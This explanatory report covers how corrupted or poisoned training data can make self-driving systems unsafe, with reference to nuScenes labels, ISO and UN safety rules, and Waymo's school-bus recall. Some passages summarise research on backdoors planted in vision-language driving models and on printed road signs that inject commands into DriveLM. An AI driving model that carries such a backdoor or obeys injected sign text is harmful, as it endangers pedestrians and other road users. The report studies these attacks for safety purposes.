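# Corrupted training data in self-driving systems: how it causes unsafe driving and what robust training must guarantee

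## What does a self-driving system learn, and how can its training be corrupted?

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human driver. Programmers write part of that software by hand. The rest consists of neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train these networks on recorded drives, labels and simulated traffic, adjusting the weights until the outputs fit the data. Training-time corruption is any error in the material a network learns from, whether accidental or deliberate.

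The public dataset nuScenes holds 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Annotators drew a box around each object and assigned it to one of 23 classes, including one for wheelchair users. The official detection task has only ten classes. According to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the dataset's makers merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 boxes. Children, construction workers and police officers went into "pedestrian", while wheelchair users, strollers and people on scooters and similar devices went into "void". Rarity alone does not explain why police officers were kept and wheelchair users were not, since the nuScenes data card lists 727 boxes for police officers and 503 for wheelchair users, against 208,240 for adult pedestrians.

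If a company trains a car's detector on the ten classes, ordinary training counts anything without a label as background, so the detector learns to treat a person in a wheelchair as part of the street. The test data use the same class list, so the car can pass even if its detector misses every wheelchair user. If the detector labels a wheelchair user "pedestrian", the test counts that as a false alarm.

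This car is hypothetical, and dropping rare classes is a defensible choice for a research benchmark. It becomes an error when the benchmark's labels are assumed to cover everyone a car will meet. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, from the US disability-rights organisation DREDF, recounts a similar failure. A researcher tested a model on images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backward with her feet. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should go ahead, which would have hit her. One test does not establish that the training data were to blame, though missing examples seem the most likely cause.

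### The parts of a driving system

Driving software performs four tasks. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of the objects, lanes and traffic lights in the scene. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. In the wheelchair case, the error is in perception. The car can still drive at the person when the later stages work correctly, because there is no person for prediction to track and planning receives a description of an empty lane.

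A modular system gives each job to a separate component. Engineers can inspect what passes between components, such as the list of detected objects, but *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors accumulate across these interfaces. An end-to-end system is a single trainable model that turns sensor readings into driving actions, so training can adjust every weight to improve the driving itself. Many designs fall in between. For example, UniAD, a well-known research model, keeps recognisable perception and prediction stages but trains them jointly with the planner.

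A system's design affects where a training error ends up. In a modular system, a wrong box label changes the weights of the perception component, and engineers can look for the damage in that component's object list. In an end-to-end system, a wrongly recorded steering action can change weights anywhere in the network, and there may be no object list to check for a missing wheelchair user.

Vision-language driving models add a language model already trained on large collections of text and images. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) explains the motive: an end-to-end model without language offers no principled way to inspect its reasoning, steer it with commands or draw on general knowledge of the world. The added knowledge helps with unusual situations, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more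 similar than people think* lists the drawbacks: slow and unpredictable response times, poor judgement of exact positions, and a tendency to overlook real objects or hallucinate others.

Deployed systems mix these designs. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company has replaced many small modules with a few large models, but it rejects a pure end-to-end network and checks each proposed trajectory in a separate validation layer. In the main model, described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a fast network fuses the sensor readings, a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, and both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president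 argued that rivals' single end-to-end systems introduce risks. Waymo is not a neutral judge, because it has worked on self-driving for more than 15 years and has a lead to protect. Its validation layer is also partly learned, and it would help the wheelchair user only if it did not depend on the same faulty perception.

### How the models use data

Most perception models are trained by supervised learning. The training set consists of pairs (x, y), where x might be a camera image and y the boxes that label the objects in it. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from y, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Because y is the only standard of correctness in this process, if y omits a person, the loss on that pair falls when the model omits the person too.

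Behaviour cloning applies the same procedure to driving decisions, where x is the traffic situation and y is what a human or other expert driver did in it. Recorded drivers speed and cut corners, and the model copies these habits. Xu and colleagues also describe how the model's errors compound. A small mistake takes the car into a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where its next mistake is likely to be larger.

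Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed set of recorded drives, but each step carries a reward, a number that scores what happened. The algorithm looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. Since it cannot test actions, it has to estimate the value of those nobody took in the recordings, and practical methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour to limit estimation errors. The reward can also be wrong. Safety, comfort, speed and legality usually have to be combined into one number, and a poor formula can favour a faster trip over keeping a safe gap.

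A world model predicts how the traffic scene will develop over the next few seconds. It needs no human labels, because the later frames of each recording show what happened. Developers use world models inside the planner and to generate artificial traffic for training other models. If a world model learns false dynamics, the planner may rely on a future that will not happen. For example, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, trained a world model to predict that an oncoming delivery rider would vanish. Driving models may also train in artificial traffic that behaves wrongly.

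### Where the training data come from

Training data starts with fleet logs, in which test cars, customers' cars and robotaxis record what their sensors measured and how the vehicle moved. When sensors slip out of calibration or their clocks drift apart, a box drawn around an object in the lidar data no longer lines up with that object in the camera image. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) explain in *nuScenes Revisited* that they checked calibration for every log and discarded whole scenes when they could not synchronize camera and lidar. They never released the data from the cars' blind-spot lidars because the quality was too poor. Logs also contain few of the rare events that matter most.

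Companies increasingly train their driving software on records of its own driving. Waymo's driverless mileage now far exceeds the manual driving data it used to rely on. A trained model called a critic flags poor driving in these logs, and the flagged events are used to create improved examples. This process can correct many faults, but it can miss errors that the critic shares with the driving software, because an event the critic does not flag may never be selected for correction.

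Human annotators, often at an outside firm, add the labels. Scale AI labelled nuScenes, and Fong and colleagues concede that the rounds of quality assurance were undocumented, which they say is typical of the field. They then checked the tracks by hand and found several missing annotations when they watched the scenes as video. Other datasets have been worse. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, found problems in 33% of the 15,000 images in one popular driving dataset.

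No company can pay people to label everything, so companies also use automatic labels produced by another model. Xu and colleagues name misalignment, drift over time and noise as the risks, and recommend human labels for rare or safety-critical scenes and automatic ones for common scenes. This is sensible but requires knowing which scenes are which. If the labelling model overlooks a wheelchair user, the scene looks like an ordinary empty crossing and is left to automatic labelling. A labelling model also tends to miss the same kind of person each time, unlike a tired annotator, who misses people more or less at random. Distillation, in which a small on-board model learns to imitate a large one, can pass errors on in the same way.

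Public datasets let universities and start-ups work on self-driving without a fleet of cars. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024) reviews 265 of them and tests three published detectors on the night scenes of nuScenes. For a detector that uses only lidar, mean average precision (an accuracy score out of 100) fell from 60.5 to 32.4. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *nuScenes*, the paper that introduced the dataset, notes that the night scenes contain very few objects and that poor visibility makes labelling harder. Other groups have built question-answering, mapping and 3D-occupancy datasets on top of nuScenes, and these can inherit such gaps and errors.

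Simulation lets a self-driving system train on situations that are rare on real roads. Waymo (2026) describes billions of virtual miles, with a generative world model that can turn a real recording into an invented emergency. But a simulator can teach unsafe driving if its pedestrians always jump clear or its wet roads grip like dry ones. There are ways to measure a simulator's realism, but no common one. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the start-up Waabi reports a score of 99.7% by its own method, and its founder argues that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on simulated driving tests.

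Pretrained weights are the least transparent source. A developer who starts from someone else's model inherits whatever that model learned, usually without seeing the data it was trained on. Errors in shared weights also spread widely within a company. Waymo, for example, trained the vision-language part of its foundation model using Google's Gemini, and it adapts that single foundation model into its driver, simulator and critic.

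### What counts as training-time corruption

Corruption can therefore enter through the recordings, labels, rewards or starting weights. Cases of corruption differ in whether someone intended the error and whether it makes the model worse everywhere or only in particular situations.

| | Worse almost everywhere | Worse in particular cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | A loose camera mount shifts the boxes in most recordings | A class list leaves out wheelchair users |
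| Deliberate | An attacker scrambles labels to make the whole model useless | An attacker teaches the model to misread one sign |

Deliberately corrupting training data is called poisoning. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides poisoning attacks by aim. Availability attacks lower performance in general. Targeted attacks cause errors on one or a few chosen inputs, and subpopulation attacks cause them on a whole group of inputs, such as one kind of road user. A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when a particular trigger, such as a certain sticker, is present. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports planting one without lowering the model's ordinary test scores.

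Whether the corruption was deliberate matters for prevention and for the law. For testing, how widely it affects the system's driving matters more. A general loss of quality lowers the average score, but a fault confined to wheelchair users can leave the average unchanged.

Formally, D is a clean training set of n examples, and the developer actually trains on D', which can be made from D by adding, deleting or changing at most r examples. The number r is the corruption budget, and when the corruption is deliberate, the share of corrupted training examples is the poisoning rate. Gupta and Passerone write D' = D ∪ Δ, where Δ holds the injected, altered or mislabelled samples and its size may not exceed a budget ε. Their attacker picks Δ to do the most damage while keeping D' similar enough to D to pass data checks. A guarantee that covers every D' within the budget also covers accidental corruption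 within that budget, even though nobody chose it to do damage.

Even a small r can remove a whole group. In nuScenes, wheelchair users, strollers and people on scooters and similar devices make up 1,970 boxes in total, about 0.17% of all boxes.

The figure also depends on what one counts. A nuScenes scene contributes about 40 labelled frames, so a miscalibrated sensor in one scene corrupts one example if the unit is the scene and about 40 if it is the frame. A budget that seems large in frames may therefore not cover one afternoon of recording with a faulty sensor. Also, r counts only corrupted examples. Faulty pretrained weights or a badly chosen reward formula can ruin a model even when D is clean, so they need separate assumptions.

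### Faults at driving time

Mud on a lens or a misleading roadside sign can also make a car drive badly, but in these cases a soundly trained model receives a bad input. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with written commands in the view of DriveLM, a vision-language driving system, and the attack succeeded in 81.8% of cases. In one case, described in The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the model chose to turn left although pedestrians were crossing. The attack needed no access to the model's weights or training data.

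A backdoor also needs a trigger on the road, such as a sticker, but the trigger works only because of what the model learned in training. The same model trained on clean data would treat the sticker like any other. Retraining on clean data would therefore distinguish the two kinds of fault, if the developer knew which data were clean.

A fault that occurs during driving can also corrupt the training data. When a company trains on its own fleet's recordings, frames shot through a muddy lens enter the next training set unless someone filters them out.

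## How safe must a self-driving system be, and what do standards require of its training data?

No international rule gives a single figure for how safe a self-driving car must be. The usual requirement is the absence of unreasonable risk, and manufacturers have to turn that phrase into numbers themselves. A common choice is a positive risk balance, which means that the car causes fewer injuries than human drivers would in the same traffic. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, explain how BMW applied this idea to a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. Their condition is

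k · λ(system) < λ(human),

where λ is the number of injuries of a given severity per hour of driving and k is a safety factor greater than 1. In an example with invented accident figures, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, so λ(human) is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With k = 2, the system would have to stay below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸.

Because λ averages over everyone the car meets, it can hide a danger to a small group. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair. A car could be 100 times as dangerous to wheelchair users as a human driver is, but the extra injuries would equal only about a tenth of the human total, so the car would still pass if it were much safer for everyone else.

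Three documents from ISO, the international standards organisation, guide the engineering work behind such a target. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply to vehicles in general, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts them to AI.

### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a vehicle's electronics, including chip failures and programming mistakes. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (how bad the injuries would be, S0 to S3), exposure (how often the situation arises, E1 to E4) and controllability (how hard it is for people to avoid the harm, C0 to C3). The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the official table, which amounts to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives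 B and 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A driverless car that fails to notice pedestrians would presumably score 10, since the injuries can be fatal, pedestrians are common on city streets and there is no driver to step in.

The level determines how much work the developers must do. For hardware, they use known component failure rates to calculate how often random faults would breach a safety requirement, and the result must stay below the level's limit. Werling and colleagues illustrate the size of such limits with IEC 61508, a safety standard for many industries, whose strictest level allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Engineers have no accepted way to calculate such a rate for software, so the level instead determines which design and testing practices they must follow.

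A neural network fits neither treatment well, because it misses some pedestrians even when the hardware works and the code is correct. Werling and colleagues object that ISO 26262 is based on fixing every error that testing finds. Their example is a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres, with a distance error of at most one metre. No current perception system can meet it every time, however many errors engineers fix. They also point out that the analysis starts from a specification of what the car should do and covers only departures from it. If no requirement mentions potholes, the analysis leaves them out, and the same would be true of wheelchair users.

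ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough, such as a camera that cannot detect an obstacle in certain light. In an example from Abbaspour and colleagues, a car drives on an ordinary road beside a motorway. Its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway, so the car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. Under ISO 26262 the hazard scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and quality management is enough, on the grounds that the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 requires further analysis of any hazard with severity and controllability above zero. The possible causes that Abbaspour and colleagues identified included a hidden error in what the model had learned.

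Corrupted training data fits neither of these two standards well. If a detector misses wheelchair users because its class list left them out, the hardware and code work correctly, so ISO 26262 has little to offer, and the fault looks like an insufficiency under ISO 21448. If the class list did include wheelchair users but a faulty script at the labelling firm deleted their boxes, the car makes the same mistake, yet it no longer works as designed, because the design called for those boxes. One could treat the damaged label file as a development fault and so apply ISO 26262, but that standard's practices were made for code and circuits, and nobody can review millions of labels line by line. Werling and colleagues warn in general terms of responsibility gaps where the two standards meet, and corrupted data seems likely to fall into one.

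### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of data

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. One annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk. The document therefore focuses on principles for building an assurance argument, which uses evidence to show that the AI parts of a particular vehicle are safe enough. This argument becomes part of the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system poses no unreasonable risk.

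ISO/PAS 8800 has a full clause on data. Hawkins (2025) lists its requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide from the British standards body BSI. Developers must define a lifecycle for every dataset, from gathering through checking to maintenance. They must analyse each dataset for insufficiencies, find the root causes and work out whether any of them could breach a safety requirement. They must then write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate those insufficiencies, and be able to trace the links between these requirements and the AI system's safety requirements.

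For the wheelchair case, the chain would start with a safety requirement to detect everyone on the road. The developer would then analyse the dataset to find which people the class list leaves out, and a dataset requirement would set a minimum number of labelled wheelchair users in varied light and weather. A developer who did this properly would probably catch the missing class, but only if somebody thought of wheelchair users during the analysis.

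Hawkins works through a different example, a detector for stop signs. The guide starts with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Using the car's stopping distance and the number of camera frames it gets of each sign, the guide then derives a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres, and to place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. For the model, this becomes a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must hold in rain, fog, glare and darkness and for damaged or partly hidden signs. In the dataset, images must resemble what the car's own camera will record, each bounding box must enclose the whole sign, every type of sign must have the same number of examples, and every viable combination of conditions must appear.

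The example is careful and would expose many ordinary faults, but some forms of corruption could still pass. A detector with an overall detection rate of 95% might miss one frame in twenty of every stop sign, which is harmless because the car sees the sign in the other nineteen. A detector with the same rate might instead miss every frame of one stop sign in twenty. The car would then run that sign, and this is the pattern a backdoor produces.

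To keep the labels accurate, Hawkins calls for training the annotators and inspecting a random sample of boxes. The dataset holds about 52,000 images. If 50 of them carry a wrong label and inspectors look at 1,000 images, there is a 38% chance that they see none of the 50. If they do find one, it may look like an isolated slip. The guide also starts from the weights of a model previously used in an autonomous truck, because trucks and cars meet similar scenes. This similarity is a good reason to expect fast learning, but it doesn't show whether the truck's training data contained errors. The best protection in the example is a separate verification dataset made by people outside the development team, who are less likely to repeat the team's mistakes, but this dataset would reveal a backdoor only if it happened to contain the trigger.

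Hawkins does not try to cover every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800, so some of these gaps may be in the example rather than the standard. But others have also found it difficult to turn the standard's principles into checks. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm conclude that there is too little published guidance on how to turn the desired properties of a dataset into measurable limits and evidence. The motorway example in the 2026 Qualcomm paper includes one helpful limit, which is that accuracy may not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads. A similar limit for types of road user would expose a detector that fails on wheelchair users, provided the test set labels them and contains enough of them to measure the difference.

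Werling and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800, unlike ISO 26262, does not vary its implementation methods with the integrity level, which reflects how dangerous a failure would be. It therefore lists the same methods for a pedestrian detector as for a much less critical model.

### From a vehicle-level target to a detector

Werling and colleagues' main criticism of ISO/PAS 8800 is that its method presupposes that somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They argue that those standards do not supply such a breakdown for cars that drive without constant supervision, because ISO 26262 cannot handle inherently uncertain components and ISO 21448 recommends a breakdown but is vague about how to do it. Werling and colleagues are promoting their own framework, but the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800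 supports their description of its scope, since it leaves hazard and risk analysis to other standards.

The worked examples have the same gap. Hawkins never says how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are permissible, so a reader cannot check whether 95% of frames is strict enough. In the motorway example, the perception module may make one false classification in ten hours, while the suggested target for the car is at most 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre. At 100 km/h, ten hours is 1,000 kilometres, so the module may err 1,000 times as often as the car may have an undesired event. The two figures are compatible only if at most one error in 1,000 causes an undesired event, and the paper leaves that to later testing.

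Werling and colleagues do give a method for the breakdown. The following example applies it to a driverless car that fails to yield to pedestrians, with invented numbers. Suppose that careful human drivers cause 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour in this way, and that the manufacturer chooses k = 10. The car may then cause at most 10⁻⁸ per hour. The injury rate is a product of four factors:

λ(injury) = λ(s) · p(b) · p(c) · p(i).

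Here λ(s) is the number of times per hour the car must yield to a pedestrian, and p(b) is the probability that it fails to yield. p(c) is the probability that a failure leads to a collision, and p(i) is the probability that a collision causes a severe or fatal injury. With one encounter per hour, p(c) = 0.5 and p(i) = 0.2, the permitted p(b) is 10⁻⁸ / (1 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 10⁻⁷, or one failure to yield in ten million encounters.

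A failure in any part of the driving software can cause the car not to yield, and for such small probabilities the parts simply add up. The manufacturer might divide the total like this:

| Part of the system | Permitted failures per encounter | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | One in 20 million |
| Prediction and planning | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | One in 33 million |
| Control and brakes | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | One in 50 million |

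No developer could collect enough pedestrian encounters to show that a single detector misses only one in 20 million. The BMW framework instead uses redundant detectors for camera, lidar and radar. Each decides separately whether the car must brake, and the car brakes when at least two agree. If each detector misses a pedestrian with probability p, and the misses are independent, the vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. To keep this at 5 × 10⁻⁸, p must be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 7,700 encounters, which is still demanding but possible to test.

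In their pedestrian example, Werling and colleagues assume 1,000 test encounters in which the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the uncertainty in such small counts, they estimate that the vote would fail with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A test that ignored the system's design would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so redundancy reduces the necessary data by a factor of 100.

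All of this depends on the detectors' misses being independent, and corrupted training data can destroy that independence. Suppose again that one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair. This is not an extreme assumption, since nuScenes has one wheelchair box for about every 400 boxes around adult pedestrians. If the company trained all three detectors with a class list that leaves out wheelchair users, all three may miss them every time. This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail for one shared reason. If it happens, the vote fails in at least one encounter in 1,000, which is 20,000 times the perception budget. Severe and fatal injuries then rise to 10⁻⁴ per hour, or 1,000 times the rate assumed for human drivers. A fault this large would show up in the overall average on the road, but not in pre-release tests that used the same class list.

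Werling and colleagues address this danger by having developers train the three detectors on independent datasets and look for errors in the tools they share. This helps a great deal but may not be enough. If only the camera detector is blind to wheelchair users, the car brakes for a wheelchair user only when lidar and radar both detect the person, so it fails to brake with a probability of about 2p, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplied by the one encounter in 1,000, this gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, still five times the perception budget. Also, even when datasets come from different drives, their label errors are not independent if the same labelling firm, class list or automatic labelling model was used for all of them.

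Some real cars can do better than these figures because they brake for any solid object in their path, even if they don't recognise it as a person. In this example, the vehicle-level target requires training data good enough that any group every detector misses accounts for fewer than one encounter in 20 million. A more common group would use up the whole perception budget on its own.

### The UN rules of June 2026

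On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. There are two versions, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, because two international agreements govern vehicle rules and countries differ in how they certify cars.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have a safety management system, the company procedures for managing risk over the driving system's whole life, and submit it to audit. They must also present a safety case demonstrating that the car poses no unreasonable risk, using simulation, track tests and real traffic, and show that their simulators are credible. After release, they must monitor and report on the cars' performance, and each car must have a recorder for safety-relevant data. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs'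 *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules depend more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks.

The safety benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, but the rules don't define it numerically. A proposed guidance text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats this driver as a general comparison and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may use accident statistics for a population of drivers, a model of a reference driver, or a description of how a good driver behaves. The text does not rank these approaches.

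The choice matters for corrupted training because, on a statistical reading, a car that is safer than human drivers overall can meet the benchmark while remaining unusually dangerous to a small group. That car would fail on a reading based on behaviour, because a competent and careful driver does not drive into a person in a wheelchair. The second reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, and it gives an approval authority a reason to ask about particular groups and situations.

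Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent member countries formal notice of the regulation on 30 July, and it counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months. News reports gave different dates for the new rules: *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) gave January 2027, while UN News gave roughly one month from adoption. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a different agreement, in which each country decides whether to take all or part of the regulation into national law and must give its reasons if it cannot, as explained in *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

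The same notice lists the January draft's contents as the driving task, interaction with users, the safety management system, test environments, the safety case and monitoring after release. Neither this list nor the UN News account of the final rules mentions training data. Training data would therefore most likely enter an approval indirectly. A manufacturer might include a dataset analysis under ISO/PAS 8800 as evidence in its safety case. An auditor might also ask how the management system controls labelling, though much would depend on whether the auditor thinks to do so.

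### Deliberate poisoning

Deliberate poisoning is not prominent in any of these documents. The detailed table of contents of ISO's document on AI has no heading on poisoning, attacks or cybersecurity, and its introduction describes two kinds of risk, malfunctions and insufficiencies. The data requirements in the stop-sign example guard against unrepresentative images and careless labels, but not tampering. Separate rules address attacks on vehicles, including ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, and UN Regulation No. 155, which requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system.

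This division of labour makes sense when an attacker breaks into a car's network. It suits training data less well, because a missing box has the same effect on the detector whether an annotator left it out by mistake or an attacker did so deliberately. Data engineers know the labels well but usually look for honest mistakes, while security engineers expect attackers but may not see label quality as their job. If a company divides its work as the standards do, both teams could miss a poisoned label.

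A proposal before the UN's working group on AI in vehicles, so far only a presentation, would address part of this problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it calls for an AI management system alongside the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The new system would govern how a company handles data throughout its lifecycle and how it develops its models. It would require organisational procedures rather than impose technical requirements, so it would not set a limit on label errors or a corruption budget. But it could make one part of the company answerable for the training data, whatever the cause of an error.

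According to another document on AI in vehicle safety systems, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not learn while they drive. A company that retrains a model must validate and assess it again as a new version before distributing it under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates. A single bad drive therefore cannot immediately change a car's behaviour, although errors in fleet recordings can still reach the next version.

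## Why is corrupted training especially dangerous in a vehicle?

Corrupted training data can damage a spam filter as easily as a pedestrian detector. It seems more dangerous in vehicles because the harm is physical, happens quickly, and partly falls on bystanders. Every car in a fleet may also share a fault that tests seldom reveal. These reasons are not equally strong, and the safety record of today's robotaxis is evidence against some of them.

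### Harm within seconds

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that she had minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into the collision (NHTSA, 2026).

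At 17 mph a car travels 7.6 metres per second, and hard braking on a dry road stops it in a little over 4 metres. If the detector had recognised the child half a second later, the car would have covered another 3.8 metres before it began to brake. Corrupted training can therefore do harm just by delaying detection. Labels that leave out half-hidden people could cause such a delay if the detector learns to react only to people in full view.

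Software in insulin pumps and aircraft can also injure people quickly. A driverless car can usually stop, which makes many faults harmless. But this helps little when the fault is in the part that decides whether to stop, and nobody on board can step in within half a second. The speed of the harm is therefore a good reason to worry about corrupted perception and braking decisions, but only a weak reason to worry about route choice.

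### People who never agreed to the risk

People crossing in front of a robotaxi never agreed to the risk its passengers chose, but they never agreed to drunk or distracted human drivers either. It matters more who can refuse the risk. NHTSA does not approve new driving systems in advance, as the agency explained in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025), and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. When Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, the school district could issue tickets, but the cars kept driving. The district asked Waymo to suspend service while pupils were getting on and off, and the company refused, the district told CBS News in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

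Waymo, however, calculates that its cars have had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). If this is right, the average pedestrian is safer around robotaxis and would have good reason to agree to them. The objection still applies to people whose risk goes up. A wheelchair user whom the detector cannot recognise gains nothing from other pedestrians' safety, and corrupted training data can shift risk onto such people without anyone deciding to do so.

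### One model in every car

Suppose any driver, human or artificial, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a dangerous blind spot. Among 3,000 human drivers, about three would have it. If 3,000 cars share one model, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them has the blind spot and a 0.1% chance that they all do. The expected number of faulty drivers is three in both cases, but a shared fault can cause a thousand times as much harm before anyone finds it.

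A shared fault can also affect many cars at once. During power cuts in San Francisco in 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars stopped and caused gridlock (School Transportation News, *Autonomous Vehicle Implications*, 2026). The cause was infrastructure and design rather than training, but other shared faults could have more dangerous effects than stopping the cars.

### Waymo's school bus recall

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near pupils getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. The agency learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Since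 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Most of the known cases come from Austin, where all 519 of the school district's buses carry cameras. Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, but the district's lawyer wrote on 20 November that five more violations had followed (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By then the district had documented 19 cases. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

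In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had suspended service, fixed the software or planned a recall. On 3 December the agency followed with *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025), whose twelve detailed questions covered the causes of the incidents and the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus.

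Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as school buses. A release on 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on to clear the path. The remedy, which gives staying put priority over clearing the path, had been installed on every car between 5 and 17 November, so the recall required no further work. The company said that no collisions had occurred and that the cars' ability to detect and avoid people had remained fully functional.

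Neither the filing nor NHTSA's letters to Waymo mention corrupted training data. A new prediction method could involve a retrained model, but Waymo does not say whether this one did. The case illustrates how a fault shared by a whole fleet behaves, but it is not evidence that bad data caused the fault.

Waymo's explanation probably accounts for only some of the incidents. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin had counted 19 violations since classes began in August. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May, and some apparently came before the August release.

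The violations also continued after Waymo tested two of its cars for four hours in early December, using seven buses and a parking lot lent by the Austin school district. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026) reports that children were visible in seven of the recordings when the count was at least 22.

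The immediate cause of the 12 January incident was different: a remote worker's wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary, but they suggest that consulting a person is an unreliable remedy for a faulty model, even when there is time to do so.

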